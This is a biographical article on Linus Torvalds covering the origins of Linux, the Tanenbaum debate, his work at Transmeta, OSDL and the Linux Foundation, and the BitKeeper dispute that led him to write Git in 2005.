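# The career of Linus Torvalds, creator of Linux and Git

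## Student in Helsinki and the making of Linux, 1988 to 1997

Linus Torvalds is a Finnish-born programmer who wrote the first version of Linux as a student in Helsinki in 1991 and has led its development ever since. In 2005 he also wrote Git, a program that software teams use to track changes to their code. Journalists report his opinions about software, and in recent years about artificial intelligence, because he has spent about 35 years judging other people's code for a system that runs on billions of devices.

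Strictly speaking, Linux is a kernel, the core of an operating system. An operating system is the software that lets many programs share one computer, and the kernel divides the processor, memory and devices among them. Programmers write a kernel as source code, which is text in a programming language, mostly C in the case of Linux. A compiler then translates the text into instructions for a particular kind of processor. Anyone who has the source code can change the program, and a programmer who wants to offer a change sends a patch, a proposed set of changes to the source code, for review.

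Linux follows the conventions of Unix, a family of operating systems that began at Bell Labs around 1970. Torvalds developed it on Minix, a small Unix-like teaching system by Andrew Tanenbaum, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam. Minix came out in 1987, cost $169 and included its source code. Buyers could change it and post their patches, but only the publisher could distribute the complete system.

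### From a new PC to a working kernel

Torvalds began studying computer science at the University of Helsinki in the fall of 1988, alongside Lars Wirzenius, the other new Swedish-speaking student in the subject. In *The early days of Linux*, Wirzenius (2023) recalled that the two got access to a Unix server near the end of their first year and spent far too much time on Usenet, a text discussion network. Both then left for compulsory military service, returning in the fall of 1990 to take a course on C and Unix programming that also covered a fair amount of Unix kernel theory.

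In January 1991 Torvalds bought a PC with an Intel 386 processor, 4 megabytes of memory and a hard disk from a local shop that assembled computers from parts. He chose the 386 because he wanted to explore multitasking, or running several programs at once. His previous computer, a Sinclair QL, had a 32-bit Motorola processor, and he also did not want to step down to a 16-bit chip. For a couple of months he spent most of his spare time playing *Prince of Persia*. He also bought the Minix operating system because he wanted something at home like the Unix he used at the university.

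In about April 1991, Torvalds wanted only to try out the 386's facilities for switching between tasks, not to write a kernel (Torvalds, *Linux's History*, 1992). To use them he had to put the chip into protected mode, where any mistake made the machine reboot and wipe the screen before he could see what had gone wrong. He knew of no debugger that worked in that mode, so he placed endless loops at chosen points in the code. If the machine froze, the code had safely reached the loop; if it rebooted, the mistake lay earlier.

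After about two months of this he had two tasks, one printing the letter A and the other the letter B. A clock interrupted the processor at regular intervals, and each time his code could pause one task and resume the other, so a row of As on the screen changed to a row of Bs. Switching between tasks is the basic job of a multitasking kernel, and Wirzenius, who saw the program running, counts it as the first version of Linux.

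Torvalds wrote the next pieces in the order he needed them. He wrote a driver, the part of a kernel that operates one kind of device, for the keyboard, and then drivers for the serial ports, to which a modem could connect. The two tasks that had printed letters now read from and wrote to the screen and the serial line, forming a terminal program that let him dial the university and read Usenet from home. He then switched from assembly language, the processor's own instructions in readable form, to C, which sped things up. He also began to think seriously about making a better Minix than Minix. Wirzenius contributed a function for formatting text, whose core is still in the kernel.

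Torvalds then wrote a hard disk driver. By his own account, it was full of bugs and happened to work on his machine. One day he told the computer to dial the university through the hard disk instead of the modem, which overwrote the start of the disk with the dialing command and the phone number. After recovering, he added file permissions. A small file system, the code that arranges data on the disk as named files, gave him a minimal Unix. He kept the Minix disk layout because he was still using Minix to build everything.

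### The posts of 1991 and the first releases

His public messages from that year show that his plan was modest. On 3 July 1991 he asked the Minix newsgroup on Usenet where he could find POSIX, the written standard for how Unix-like systems should behave toward programs. Torvalds commented a year later that at the time of the post, some drivers and the hard disk worked, and "not too much else". He never got the standard, which cost money, but the question put him in touch with Ari Lemmke, who helped run a Finnish file server and made room there for the project. The system was at first called Freax, but Lemmke named the directory Linux, and that name stuck.

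On 25 August Torvalds told the newsgroup that he was writing a free operating system and asked what people liked and disliked in Minix. He called it "just a hobby, won't be big and professional like gnu". GNU was Richard Stallman's project to write a complete free Unix-like system. Its compiler, gcc, and its command shell, bash, already ran on Torvalds's kernel, but GNU's own kernel, the Hurd, was unfinished.

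One reader wanted to adapt, or port, the new system to his Amiga, which had a Motorola processor. Torvalds replied the next day, "Simply, I'd say that porting is impossible." He had used every feature of the 386 he could find, partly to learn about the chip. For example, he used its segmentation hardware, which other processors lacked, to give each of up to 64 tasks a separate 64-megabyte block of memory.

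In May 1992 Torvalds guessed, with a question mark, that he had released version 0.01 in late August 1991, but in July 1992 he guessed mid-September. The later guess fits the record better, since he judged from his own post of 25 August that he had not yet released it. In *Notes for linux release 0.01*, Torvalds (1991) offered the code mainly for reading. It supported a hard disk, a screen, serial lines and a Finnish keyboard, and it needed Minix to get started. He gave his guiding rule as "get it working fast". He did not announce the release publicly and later doubted that anybody had ever compiled it.

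Version 0.02, which he announced on 5 October 1991, was the first he offered widely. It could run bash, gcc and several other GNU tools, but users still needed Minix to set it up. By December, version 0.11 no longer needed Minix, and the system had a mailing list. Torvalds did not need virtual memory himself, but some users had only 2 megabytes of memory and could not compile the kernel. Over Christmas he added virtual memory for them, which let the kernel move data to the disk when memory ran short.

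That feature went into version 0.12, and Torvalds said that Linux "made it" with that release. He later gave its date as 5 January 1992, but his announcement is dated 15 January (MacDonald and Torvalds, 1992). By then, other people had written substantial parts of Linux. Theodore Ts'o at MIT contributed job control, for running commands in the background, and Peter MacDonald in Canada contributed much of the work on virtual consoles, which give one screen several separate sessions. On the day of the release, Torvalds warned contributors that he would turn down large patches for a while. His courses started the next day, and he had to catch up on studying he had missed the previous semester because of Linux.

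Version 1.0 was not released until March 1994. Its announcement, *Linux 1.0*, moved the system out of beta so that distributors could build on it. Wirzenius remembers that the developers felt there was nothing more to add. They held an event for the Finnish computer press and a television crew, while a computer ceremonially compiled the new version in the background. Torvalds told them that commercial Unix for a PC cost so much that it was easier to write one's own.

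### Why he changed the license

Torvalds released Linux 0.01 under his own terms. Anyone could copy and change the kernel as long as they kept the source code available and the copyright notices in place, but nobody could charge for it, "not even 'handling' costs". In December 1991 he described these terms as very lenient, but half a year later he admitted that they had been much more restrictive than GNU's. Under a strict reading, someone who copied Linux onto floppy disks for a friend without Internet access could not ask for the price of the disks.

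The alternative was the GNU General Public License (GPL), which lets anyone use, change and pass on a program, free or for money, if they pass on the source code under the same terms. In *RELEASE NOTES FOR LINUX v0.12*, Torvalds (1992) wrote that people had asked him to change the terms and that he agreed with them. He proposed that the GPL take effect on 1 February 1992, leaving code contributors time to object. *RELEASE NOTES FOR LINUX v0.95* (Torvalds, 1992), dated 7 March, put the kernel under the GNU terms.

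Accounts of why Torvalds chose the GPL differ in emphasis. Wirzenius credits the contributors, his own nagging and a talk by Stallman in Finland that he took Torvalds to in the fall of 1991. Torvalds (1999), in *The Linux Edge*, gave a more practical reason, which was that the GPL was the license of gcc, the one GNU program he really cared about, and a kernel is useless without a compiler. Neither account suggests that Torvalds had converted to Stallman's wider cause. As late as 6 February 1992, Torvalds wrote that he would feel very bad if someone could simply sell his work, which the GPL allows provided the source code goes with it.

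### The dispute with Tanenbaum

On 29 January 1992 Tanenbaum posted a message titled "LINUX is obsolete" to the Minix newsgroup. O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) reprints the exchange. Tanenbaum objected first to the structure of the kernel. A monolithic kernel runs the whole operating system, including process management, memory management and the file system, as a single program with full control of the machine. In a microkernel system, most of those services run as separate processes outside the kernel and send each other messages, while the small kernel mainly delivers the messages and handles interrupts. Minix used the microkernel design, and Tanenbaum called Linux's monolithic design "a giant step back into the 1970s".

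Tanenbaum's best argument concerned speed, which had been the only real case for monolithic kernels, since microkernels take time to pass messages. He pointed to published comparisons, including a paper he had co-written, in which microkernel systems ran just as fast. If the measurements were right, the monolithic design had no remaining advantage. He added that large companies were already staking their business on microkernel systems.

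Despite his sharp tone, Torvalds agreed that microkernels were nicer in theory, and wrote that he would never have started Linux if the GNU kernel had been ready the previous spring. He argued that Linux won because people could already use it. His strongest technical point was about the file system. In Minix it handled one request at a time, so a program reading a slow floppy disk held up the others. In a monolithic kernel, several processes can run the kernel's file code directly at the same time, without a queue of messages. Tanenbaum called this a mere performance hack that a single user would hardly notice, but several Minix users replied that they noticed the delays daily. Still, the example is stronger evidence against Minix than against microkernels in general. Another participant, Peter da Silva, pointed out that the Amiga's operating system passed messages and responded very quickly.

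Tanenbaum's second objection was that Linux depended on the Intel 386. He expected newer processor designs to displace the Intel line, and thought it a gross error to write an operating system for any one chip. Torvalds replied that only the interface between the kernel and other programs needed to be portable. Linux offered the standard Unix interface, so programs could move to and from it with little trouble, and the kernel was small enough to rewrite. He had written it from scratch in less than a year with no prior knowledge. Tanenbaum countered that Unix already ran on everything from PCs to Cray supercomputers, and that a portable system was not much harder to write than any other.

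The next day Torvalds apologized for the tone of his first reply. In February the discussion turned to who should control projects like Linux. Tanenbaum predicted that GNU, Minix, Linux and similar projects would only hold together with one person in charge, and asked whether Torvalds would let others take Linux in a direction he disliked. Torvalds answered that he would not try to keep control. He had suggested a mailing list to decide on releases, but nobody had responded. He expected to remain "head surgeon" for some time because he knew the code best, but said anyone who thought he did a bad job could take the source and do it themselves. Minix users did not have this option because they could distribute only patches.

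Five years later, Torvalds gave a more considered answer on microkernels in his master's thesis, *Linux* (Torvalds, 1997). He wrote that the amount of work researchers had needed to make microkernels fast was enough on its own to show that the question was far from settled. He also doubted that microkernels were simpler, because although each part may be simpler, the parts have to interact in complicated ways. He thought the design suited distributed systems better than ordinary Unix computers, and that its advantages "have been overstated in the literature".

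The first of these points is an inference from the amount of research, whereas Tanenbaum had cited measurements. Torvalds gave a better reply in *The Linux Edge*, where he observed that the tricks researchers used to speed up microkernels would speed up a traditional kernel just as well. If so, comparing a tuned microkernel with an untuned traditional kernel would prove little. In the same essay, he moved far from his 1992 concession by calling the microkernel approach "essentially a dishonest approach" to getting research money, though he doubted that the researchers were knowingly dishonest.

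### From one processor to many

In 1993 the university hired Torvalds and Wirzenius as teaching assistants and gave them a shared office. Torvalds took over its PC for work on Linux. Once, when the machine felt slow, he spent a day rewriting the kernel's command-line parser in assembly language. The change made no useful difference, and somebody later had to undo it for portability. Another time, Linux sent out faulty network packets that brought down every Sun computer on the university's network, and the university banned it until he fixed the bug.

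By then other people had moved Linux to a second processor. A group of Amiga and Atari owners had a version running on Motorola's 68000 family, but they had rewritten the kernel to do it, and Torvalds regarded the result as a separate, Linux-like system. When Digital, an American computer maker, offered him a machine with its new Alpha processor, he saw that another port of that kind would leave him with three kernels to maintain. He could not have managed three, even if the programming had been feasible. He decided that all processors should share one body of source code, with a small separate part for each.

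Torvalds wrote that he began porting Linux to Digital's Alpha processor in 1993 and that the basics took about a year, whereas Wirzenius dates the port to 1995. Digital had its own pilot project, which treated the Alpha as a 32-bit machine because that seemed easier, while Torvalds aimed for a clean 64-bit version. Digital's kernel started up first, but Torvalds's proved more versatile, and the company dropped its own.

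Porting Linux to the Alpha exposed assumptions that nobody had noticed while it ran only on Intel chips. The old code used two of C's number types, `int` and `long`, interchangeably because both held 32 bits on a 386, but their sizes differed on the Alpha. It also used single bytes as signals between parts of the kernel, which worked only if the processor changed a byte in one uninterruptible step. The Alpha needed several instructions, so the code failed in ways that were hard to spot. Torvalds also had to rewrite memory management and separate the general code from the processor-specific code.

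In the thesis he explained the reasoning behind the new design and named three aims for Linux. The first was simplicity, because errors in a kernel do more harm than errors elsewhere and a complex design is harder to check. The second was efficiency, because almost everything a computer does involves the kernel, and users should never notice it slowing the machine down. The third was compatibility, because most people do not care how a kernel works as long as their programs run. Compatibility with Unix also gave Linux a large stock of free software from the start.

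Portability can easily conflict with the second aim. Torvalds adopted the usual method, which is to write the shared code for an imaginary computer that has the features common to real ones. A thin layer for each processor then translates the imaginary computer's operations into the real one's instructions. Such a layer normally slows the system, because the computer has to translate at every step while it runs. Torvalds avoided most of this slowdown by putting the layer into the source code. The compiler combines the shared code with the layer for the chosen processor before the kernel runs, and leaves out whatever that processor does not need.

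His treatment of caches is a good example. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and the copies can go out of date. On some Sparc processors, made for Sun's workstations, the kernel has to clear the cache itself. The shared code therefore calls an operation such as `flush_cache_page()` wherever stale copies could cause trouble. On Intel and Alpha machines the hardware does this, so their layers define the operation as empty and the compiler removes it, leaving nothing to slow those machines down.

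How well this works depends on the choice of imaginary computer. If it is too abstract, each processor needs a lot of its own code, and if it is too detailed, it fits some processors badly. Torvalds read the manuals for the memory systems of four processor families and wrote for what they had in common. He aimed to support only machines he considered reasonably sane. David Miller's port to the Sparc was a hard test, because Sparc models differed widely and many stored the bytes of a number in the opposite order from Intel's processors. The port succeeded, and by January 1997 Linux supported seven processor families to some degree. Torvalds added portability to his list as a fourth aim.

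Tanenbaum and Torvalds were each partly right about portability in their 1992 dispute. Tanenbaum had said that the Linux kernel's code should be portable, and Torvalds later rewrote much of it to make it so. But he did this without a microkernel, and the Intel processor line that Tanenbaum expected to fade was still by far the most popular platform for Linux.

The thesis's title page is dated 31 January 1997, though some biographies date it to 1991, when most of its subject matter did not yet exist. Torvalds graduated in 1997 and moved to the United States to work for the company Transmeta. By then he strongly disliked CVS, a version control system that Wirzenius had made him use for a course project in 1995.

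## Employers and honors since 1997

In October 1996 Torvalds told other Linux developers that he was taking a job in California and that they should not panic. His message, preserved in Boston Linux & Unix's *Linus has a real job* (1996), promised that the new job description would "explicitly say that I'll be doing Linux part time". He said that his new employer, Transmeta, did not sell Linux, but he would not say what it was making.

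Transmeta was developing a low-power processor that relied on software for much of its work. According to *Transmeta's magic show* (Geppert and Perry, 2000), David Ditzel and Colin Hunter started the company in 1995, after Ditzel left Sun Microsystems, where he had been chief technical officer of the Sparc processor business. H. Peter Anvin, a Swedish kernel developer who already worked at Transmeta, carried the company's invitation to Torvalds in Finland. Torvalds told Stark, in *Linus Torvalds*, that after his first day of talks in California he thought, "These people are CRAZY!" The company had no chip, and its simulations ran extremely slowly. By the next day he had decided that he wanted to work for a company doing something that odd.

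Torvalds started in early 1997. He remembered a staff of about 60, five to ten of whom worked on software, while Geppert and Perry counted about a hundred people by late 1996. By either count, the software team was small for a company whose product depended on software.

### Running PC programs on a different chip

PC programs consist of x86 instructions, which Intel's 386 and its successors execute. By the 1990s, Intel's chips needed a lot of circuitry to break these complicated instructions into simpler operations and work out which could run at the same time. This circuitry used power and gave off heat. Transmeta moved the job into software. Its chip, Crusoe, executed only its own long instructions, each containing up to four simple operations that ran at once. A program named the Code Morphing software converted x86 instructions into Crusoe's while the user's programs ran. Klaiber (2000),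 in *The Technology Behind Crusoe Processors*, a Transmeta paper, put the reduction in logic transistors at roughly three quarters compared with a similar conventional chip. Geppert and Perry put it at about half.

Dehnert, Grant and colleagues (2003) describe the conversion in *The Transmeta Code Morphing Software*. At first an interpreter executed the x86 instructions one at a time, which was slow but needed no preparation. It also counted how often each stretch of code ran. Once the count passed a threshold, a translator converted that stretch and the code around it, up to 200 x86 instructions, into Crusoe's own instructions. The software stored this translation in a reserved part of memory, and the chip ran it directly whenever the program came back to the same code.

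Klaiber gives an example with four x86 instructions. Converting them one by one yields six operations, two of which fetch the same value from memory. The translator removes the second fetch and packs the remaining five operations into two long instructions. This optimization takes time, which the chip recovers only if the code runs many times. Most programs do repeat code this way, and Klaiber notes that less than 10% of a program's code often accounts for more than 95% of its running time.

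Packing instructions efficiently meant changing their order, so when one failed, an operation from later in the program might already have taken effect. Crusoe therefore kept a second copy of its registers, the small storage slots inside a processor, and held back changes to memory until a translation had finished. After a failure, the chip restored the earlier state, and the interpreter usually reran the original instructions in their proper order.

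### When a program rewrites itself

A program can also overwrite its own instructions while it runs, as the game *Doom* did in its busiest loops. Such programs typically change a number inside an instruction just before a loop begins. If the software has already translated the loop, the stored translation still contains the old number, and running it gives a wrong result.

Torvalds raised the problem of self-modifying code himself on 19 January 2000, the day Transmeta presented Crusoe, and was surprised that nobody had asked about it. In his interview with Searls (2000), in *Studly Work*, he compared translating x86 programs with translating Java, whose designers intended its programs for translation and could rule out self-modifying code. With x86, he said, "you have to allow self-modifying code, because it's a fact of life".

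To guard against changes to the original instructions, Transmeta first write-protected the page, a 4,096-byte block of memory, that held them. An attempt to write there interrupted the program, and the software discarded every translation made from that page. This was safe but often wasteful, because Windows allows data and instructions to share a page, and a program that only updated data could cause valid translations to be discarded. Transmeta's engineers then protected pieces of a page as small as 128 bytes. In simulations by Dehnert and colleagues, Windows 98 needed 3.8 times as many Crusoe instructions to start without this finer protection. But even a 128-byte piece could contain both code and data.

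Torvalds was one of seven inventors of another method, US patent 6,594,821, which Banning, Anvin and colleagues (2003) described in *Translation consistency checking for modified target instructions by comparing to original copy*. The software keeps a copy of the original x86 instructions with their translation. Before running the translation, it compares the copy with the instructions now in memory and discards the translation if they differ. Because this comparison catches any change, the software can lift the write protection, and the program can update nearby data without interruption.

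The translated code may itself write to memory, however, and alter an instruction a few steps ahead, which a single check at the start would miss. Banning and colleagues illustrate the solution with five instructions, A to E. If C writes to memory, the software checks A, B and C before the write takes effect, and D and E afterward. For programs that keep changing a number inside an instruction, the translation fetches the current number each time it runs, and the check skips that number.

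When Dehnert and colleagues forced every translation in their simulations to check itself, the translated code grew by 83% on average and the chip executed 51% more instructions, so Transmeta used the method selectively. The patent also covers a variant with less overhead, in which the software checks a translation once after a suspicious write and then restores the write protection. This technique raised the frame rate of a demonstration of the game *Quake* by 28%.

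The patent credits its seven inventors jointly, so Torvalds's contribution is unclear. Patent Leaderboard's *Linus Torvalds* lists a second Transmeta patent from 2003, on quickly finding the right translation when a program calculates where to jump next. Colleagues also valued his ability to find faults. Dave Taylor, a co-developer of *Quake* who had joined Transmeta, told Stark that Torvalds could look at a faulty Linux display and predict where in 100,000 lines of code the problem lay, and was right nine times out of ten. Taylor was praising a friend, but the skill was relevant to Transmeta, where much of the work was tracing faults across a chip, its translation software and an operating system.

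### Crusoe's launch and Transmeta's failure

The first chips came back from the factory in August 1998. They ran Unix tests as fast as the engineers had hoped, but Windows tests far more slowly. Most of the engineers had a Unix background and had not realized how much old 16-bit code Windows 95 still contained. Redesigning the chip took about another year.

By the launch, Transmeta had spent more than $100 million and told the public almost nothing. In *Transmeta Unveils Crusoe*, Diefendorff (2000) attributed the excitement partly to that secrecy and partly to famous employees such as Torvalds. Company executives called him "key" to Crusoe's software, according to Linux Today's *Torvalds at Transmeta*, though he told the crowd he was not supposed to be the main attraction. He was also fairly cautious about the product, pointing out to Searls that customers would compare Transmeta's first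 generation with a competitor's fifteenth.

Transmeta raised $273 million when it went public later that year, but its sales fell from $35.6 million in 2001 to $17.3 million in 2003. MIT Technology Review's *A Breakthrough Isn't Enough* blames the company's own mistakes. Its chips arrived late, partly because its manufacturer had trouble with a new production process, and the translation software was costly to maintain. Intel then released its own low-power chip in 2003. In IEEE Spectrum's *Crusoe Processor*, Ditzel said instead that the chips came several years before the market for low-power computers took off. Timing alone cannot explain the failure, since customers who wanted such chips had to wait for them. Parts of the technology later appeared in chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia.

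Novafora, a developer of video processors, completed its purchase of Transmeta in January 2009 (Novafora, 2009). It had agreed to pay $255.6 million and had gone out of business by August, according to Design & Reuse's *Transmeta buyer Novafora goes under, says report* (2009).

### Linux on company time

Torvalds led Linux throughout his years at Transmeta. In *The Linus Interview*, published by Linux Magazine in May 1999, he said his contract let him work on Linux during company hours without the results becoming Transmeta's property. He received about 150 emails a day and spent 90% of his time managing instead of writing code. He had also handed the stable 2.0 version to Alan Cox, another leading kernel developer, who had maintained it for the past year while Torvalds concentrated on new development.

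Torvalds's work on Linux overlapped to some extent with his job at Transmeta, though when a magazine asked how, he answered, "They aren't supposed to!" Transmeta wanted Linux to run on small portable devices with little storage, and by January 2000 he had added a suitable compressed file system to the standard kernel.

Linux companies had also tried to hire him. Some offered 10% more than whatever Transmeta would pay, without requiring him to do anything in particular. He refused because his presence would have let one company present its product as the real Linux, and he wanted the vendors to compete on technical merit. He similarly told Stark that he did not want to polarize the Linux market.

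Torvalds worked for neither Red Hat nor VA Linux, but both companies had built their business on Linux and gave him stock options in gratitude. They went public in 1999, and his holdings were briefly worth about $20 million on paper. He eventually made much less, according to a profile on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The Red Hat stock brought him about $1 million, while his shares in VA and Transmeta were not worth very much by the time he could sell them.

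Torvalds also owns the trademark on the name Linux, which the GPL does not cover. *Changes at the Linux Mark Institute* recounts how William Della Croce registered the name in the United States and tried to make the small Linux companies of the day pay for it. Torvalds and four other plaintiffs sued. In August 1997 Della Croce transferred the trademark to Torvalds as part of a settlement announced in Linux Journal's *Ownership of Linux Trademark Resolved* (1997). The Linux Foundation now manages the trademark for him. Under the terms in its *The Linux Mark*, approved applicants can use the name in their own trademarks for free if they agree not to challenge his ownership.

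### OSDL and the Linux Foundation

On 17 June 2003 Torvalds announced by email that he was taking leave from Transmeta to join Open Source Development Labs (OSDL), a nonprofit that companies had set up to promote Linux. He wrote that Transmeta had let him spend "an inordinate amount of time on Linux", but that he felt guilty about how little "real work" he was doing and wanted Linux to be his main job (Miller, *Linus Torvalds leaves Transmeta to work full-time on Linux*). OSDL named him its first fellow and quoted him as saying that he also wanted to concentrate on the coming 2.6 version (OSDL, 2003). He told CRN that he had been stuck in a rut and that Transmeta had become a very different company from the one he joined (*Torvalds*).

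CRN asked Torvalds whether his move to OSDL had been influenced by the software company SCO's lawsuit against IBM for allegedly putting Unix code into Linux. He denied any connection and joked that nobody was evacuating the planet because of SCO. He stayed in California at first, then moved in 2004 to Oregon, where OSDL had its headquarters. He was still working for OSDL when he wrote Git in 2005.

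The computer industry funded OSDL. Its main backers included IBM, Intel, HP, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC, and Transmeta and the Linux vendors Red Hat and SuSE were also sponsors. Its chief executive had spent 17 years at IBM, and its chairman still worked there. Torvalds nevertheless called OSDL "the perfect setting for vendor-independent and neutral Linux development".

Babcock's *Linux Foundation Formed With Backing From HP, IBM, Intel* (2007) reports that in December 2006 OSDL announced it would cut nine of its 28 staff, and its chief executive resigned. On 22 January 2007 OSDL agreed to merge with the Free Standards Group, which maintained a common standard so that programs could run on different versions of Linux. The two had many of the same sponsors. Their members still had to approve the merger, which the organizations expected to complete in early February. The merger created the Linux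 Foundation, which called it "vitally important" that Torvalds and other key developers remain independent (Linux Foundation, 2007). According to ETHW's biography *Linus Benedict Torvalds*, he is now a fellow there, and the foundation pays him to work on the kernel full time.

The foundation in turn depends on companies that want things from Linux, and a sponsor could threaten to withdraw its money unless Torvalds accepted its code. Dan Kusnetzky, an analyst at the research company IDC, argued in 2003 that OSDL's structure guarded against favoritism, because competitors sat together on its board and none would gain an advantage over the others. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about any single company, but it works less well for interests that the sponsors share. For example, OSDL's two main industry projects aimed to improve Linux for corporate data centers and telephone networks,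 and OSDL expected Torvalds to help set priorities for such projects.

Torvalds told CRN that his work setting matters, "even if it's only because you end up talking with different people", but said his aims had not changed. In 1999 he had also described the license as a protection, because he could use any good changes companies made to Linux and ignore the bad ones. He could not turn Linux into a closed product himself either, since many other people own the copyright in parts of the kernel.

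A profile on the Internet Hall of Fame site argues that Torvalds can speak bluntly because a nonprofit pays him, whereas IBM or Red Hat would probably restrain him. It quotes him calling the chipmaker Nvidia "the single worst company" that Linux developers had dealt with. He doesn't report to any one company, though much of the money comes from companies like IBM.

### Honors

Most of Torvalds's major honors recognize his work on Linux, including the original program and the way he organized its development. According to the Computer History Museum's *Linus Torvalds*, he received the 2008 fellowship explicitly for both.

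| Year | Honor and giver | Reason given, or general purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1999, 2000 | Honorary doctorates, Stockholm University and University of Helsinki | Academic distinction |
| 2000 | Lovelace Medal, British Computer Society | Contributions to computing |
| 2001 | Takeda Award, shared with Richard Stallman and Ken Sakamura | Social and economic well-being |
| 2008 | Fellowship, Computer History Museum | Creating the Linux kernel and managing the open source development of Linux |
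| 2012 | Millennium Technology Prize, Technology Academy Finland, shared with the stem cell researcher Shinya Yamanaka | Creating an open source operating system that led to the widely used Linux kernel |
| 2012 | Internet Hall of Fame, Internet Society | Member of the first group, as an innovator |
| 2014 | Computer Pioneer Award, IEEE Computer Society | Contributions to computing made at least 15 years earlier |
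| 2018 | Masaru Ibuka Consumer Electronics Award, IEEE | Leading the development and spread of Linux |
| 2019 | Great Immigrants, Carnegie Corporation of New York | Contributions as an immigrant to the United States |

Published lists of his awards show no major honor after 2019. A profile from that year, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Linus Torvalds*, credits him with creating Git, which it calls the most widely used distributed version control system in the world.

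## Why and how he wrote Git in 2005

Wirzenius had insisted on CVS for the 1995 course project because he had watched students in earlier courses share one set of source files over the network and shout "I'm editing this file" whenever they changed something. By his account, using CVS put Torvalds off version control for years, when Torvalds only uploaded complete copies of the Linux source code to public file servers.

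A version control system records every change to a set of files, usually with its author, date and purpose. Programmers can then return to an earlier version or find the change that introduced a fault. The system also combines changes that different people make to the same files. CVS, one such system, kept the history on a central server, and only people with permission to write to that server could record a change. This works for a small team, but an open project with contributors all over the world has to decide who gets permission, and everyone else depends on those people to record their changes.

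Contributors to Linux emailed patches to Torvalds, who applied the ones he accepted by hand to his own copy of the source code. By the end of 2001 he was receiving more patches than he could handle, and leading developers were irritated that he dropped some of them, according to MIT Technology Review's *Linus's World* (2005).

### BitKeeper and its critics

Larry McVoy, the head of BitMover, had designed the version control system BitKeeper partly to keep Torvalds from burning out. Torvalds adopted it for the kernel in February 2002, calling it "the best tool for the job" (Webster, 2005, *No More Free BitKeeper*). BitKeeper was distributed, which means that all developers had their own copy of the history and could record changes there without asking anyone. Torvalds could then pull a batch of changes from a developer he trusted instead of handling every patch separately.

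BitMover let open source projects use BitKeeper for free but kept its source code closed. *BitKeeper goes open source* (Willis, 2016) describes two other conditions of free use: the program sent a record of each project's changes to BitMover's servers, and its users could not contribute to any other version control software. Richard Stallman objected to a leading free software project relying on such a tool, and Alan Cox refused to use it. Torvalds said in GitHub's *Git turns 20* (2025) that he too would have preferred open source, but "there was nothing open source that was even remotely good enough".

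### How the arrangement ended

In late February 2005 Andrew Tridgell, an Australian programmer, wrote a tool that could exchange data with BitKeeper. He was known for Samba, which lets Unix computers share files with Windows. He worked for OSDL, as Torvalds did, but on an unrelated project. In early April BitMover announced that it would withdraw the free version of BitKeeper and gave the kernel developers three months to replace it.

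St. Pierre's *BitKeeper and Linux* collected accounts from all three men. Tridgell was reverse engineering BitKeeper, working out from the outside how it communicated, and McVoy objected for two reasons. He worried that an outside tool could damage the data and that the damage could spread through more than 10,000 copies of the Linux history. An earlier accident of this kind had cost $35,000 to repair. He also thought that BitMover would be condoning the copying of its work if it did nothing. OSDL assured him that Tridgell had stopped, but McVoy concluded that he had not. The free version was already costing BitMover about $500,000 a year, and McVoy said Torvalds had encouraged him to end it.

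Tridgell replied that he wanted to help people export their data to other systems. He had never used BitKeeper, so he was never subject to its license. Later that month he showed a conference audience how little reverse engineering it had taken. He connected to a BitKeeper server with telnet, a simple program for exchanging text with another computer, and used the "help" command (wallykeyster, in *Tridgell Reveals Bitkeeper Secrets*).

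Torvalds had tried to mediate for weeks, and he mostly took McVoy's side. He thought a free competitor was fine if its developers solved the problems themselves, but not if they copied McVoy's solutions. Linux Magazine reported that Bruce Perens, a former leader of the Debian project, defended Tridgell by comparing the new tool with Samba. In 2025 Torvalds still described Tridgell's work as explicitly against BitKeeper's license, but that does not address Tridgell's point that he had never accepted the license. McVoy's commercial worry was more plausible than his fear of damaged data, since he himself described the tool as a way to pull data out of BitKeeper.

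The critics of 2002 had been right that one company could take BitKeeper away. Torvalds told St. Pierre that he had always expected to move to an open source system eventually, and that his only regret was that the move had not come a year or two later. He thought BitKeeper had given the kernel three very productive years and taught many developers what to expect from good version control.

### Ten days in April

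On 6 April, Torvalds (2005) told the kernel developers in *Kernel SCM saga* that he had stopped using BitKeeper and would be more or less offline for a week. SCM, or source code management, is another name for version control. The replies, titled *Re: Kernel SCM saga*, were divided. Daniel Phillips (2005) was pleased that Torvalds would no longer be "drinking this koolaid", while Greg KH (2005), another kernel developer, wrote that BitKeeper had helped immensely.

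Torvalds asked people not to suggest Subversion, a centralized system in the style of CVS. Karl Fogel (2005), writing for Subversion's developers, agreed that it was wrong for the kernel. Torvalds was prepared to use it as a last resort, with a few trusted people sharing the merging. But he suspected that they would then find it very hard to stop using it (quoted in Cahalan 2005). The best candidate was Monotone, which was distributed but too slow for a project of the kernel's size.

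*The guts of git*, an April 2005 article on the Linux news site LWN, quotes Torvalds's calculation of how fast he needed to apply patches. Most systems took at least half a minute to apply and record one patch to a project as large as Linux. He sometimes received 250 patches at once from Andrew Morton, one of his closest colleagues, which would take about two hours at that rate. Torvalds wanted to apply about one patch per second.

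By then he had started writing his own system. In 2007 he could not remember the exact day but thought it was around 3 April, according to DevClass' *20 years of Git* (2025).

| Date in 2005 | Step |
|---|---|
| About 3 April | Torvalds begins work |
| 7 April | Git stores its own source code |
| 12 April | Trial run with 198 kernel patches |
| 16 April | First lasting commit of the kernel's source code |
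| 18 April | First merge of separate lines of development |
| Mid-June | First full kernel release managed with Git, version 2.6.12 |
| 26 July | Junio Hamano takes over as maintainer |
| 21 December | Hamano releases Git 1.0 |

Morton supplied the patches for the trial on 12 April. Git applied all 198 in 2 minutes and 40 seconds, or about 0.8 seconds each. Torvalds did not publish the result because he wanted to check it first, and Git could not yet merge.

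People often say that Torvalds wrote Git in ten days. He told GitHub that he needed roughly that long before he could use it for the kernel, and that he had been thinking about the design for four months. Four months may be too long, since McVoy and Tridgell both dated the start of the dispute to late February. Ten days is believable because the first version was small. Torvalds remembered it as about 10,000 lines, whereas DevClass counts 1,244 in the first commit. He said in the Linux Foundation's *10 Years of Git* that the hard part was deciding how to organize the data.

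Torvalds (2005) gave several meanings for the name in Git's README file, including a random three-letter combination and, for when the program works, "global information tracker". In British slang, a git is an unpleasant or silly person, and Torvalds joked that he named all his projects after himself.

### How Git stores a project

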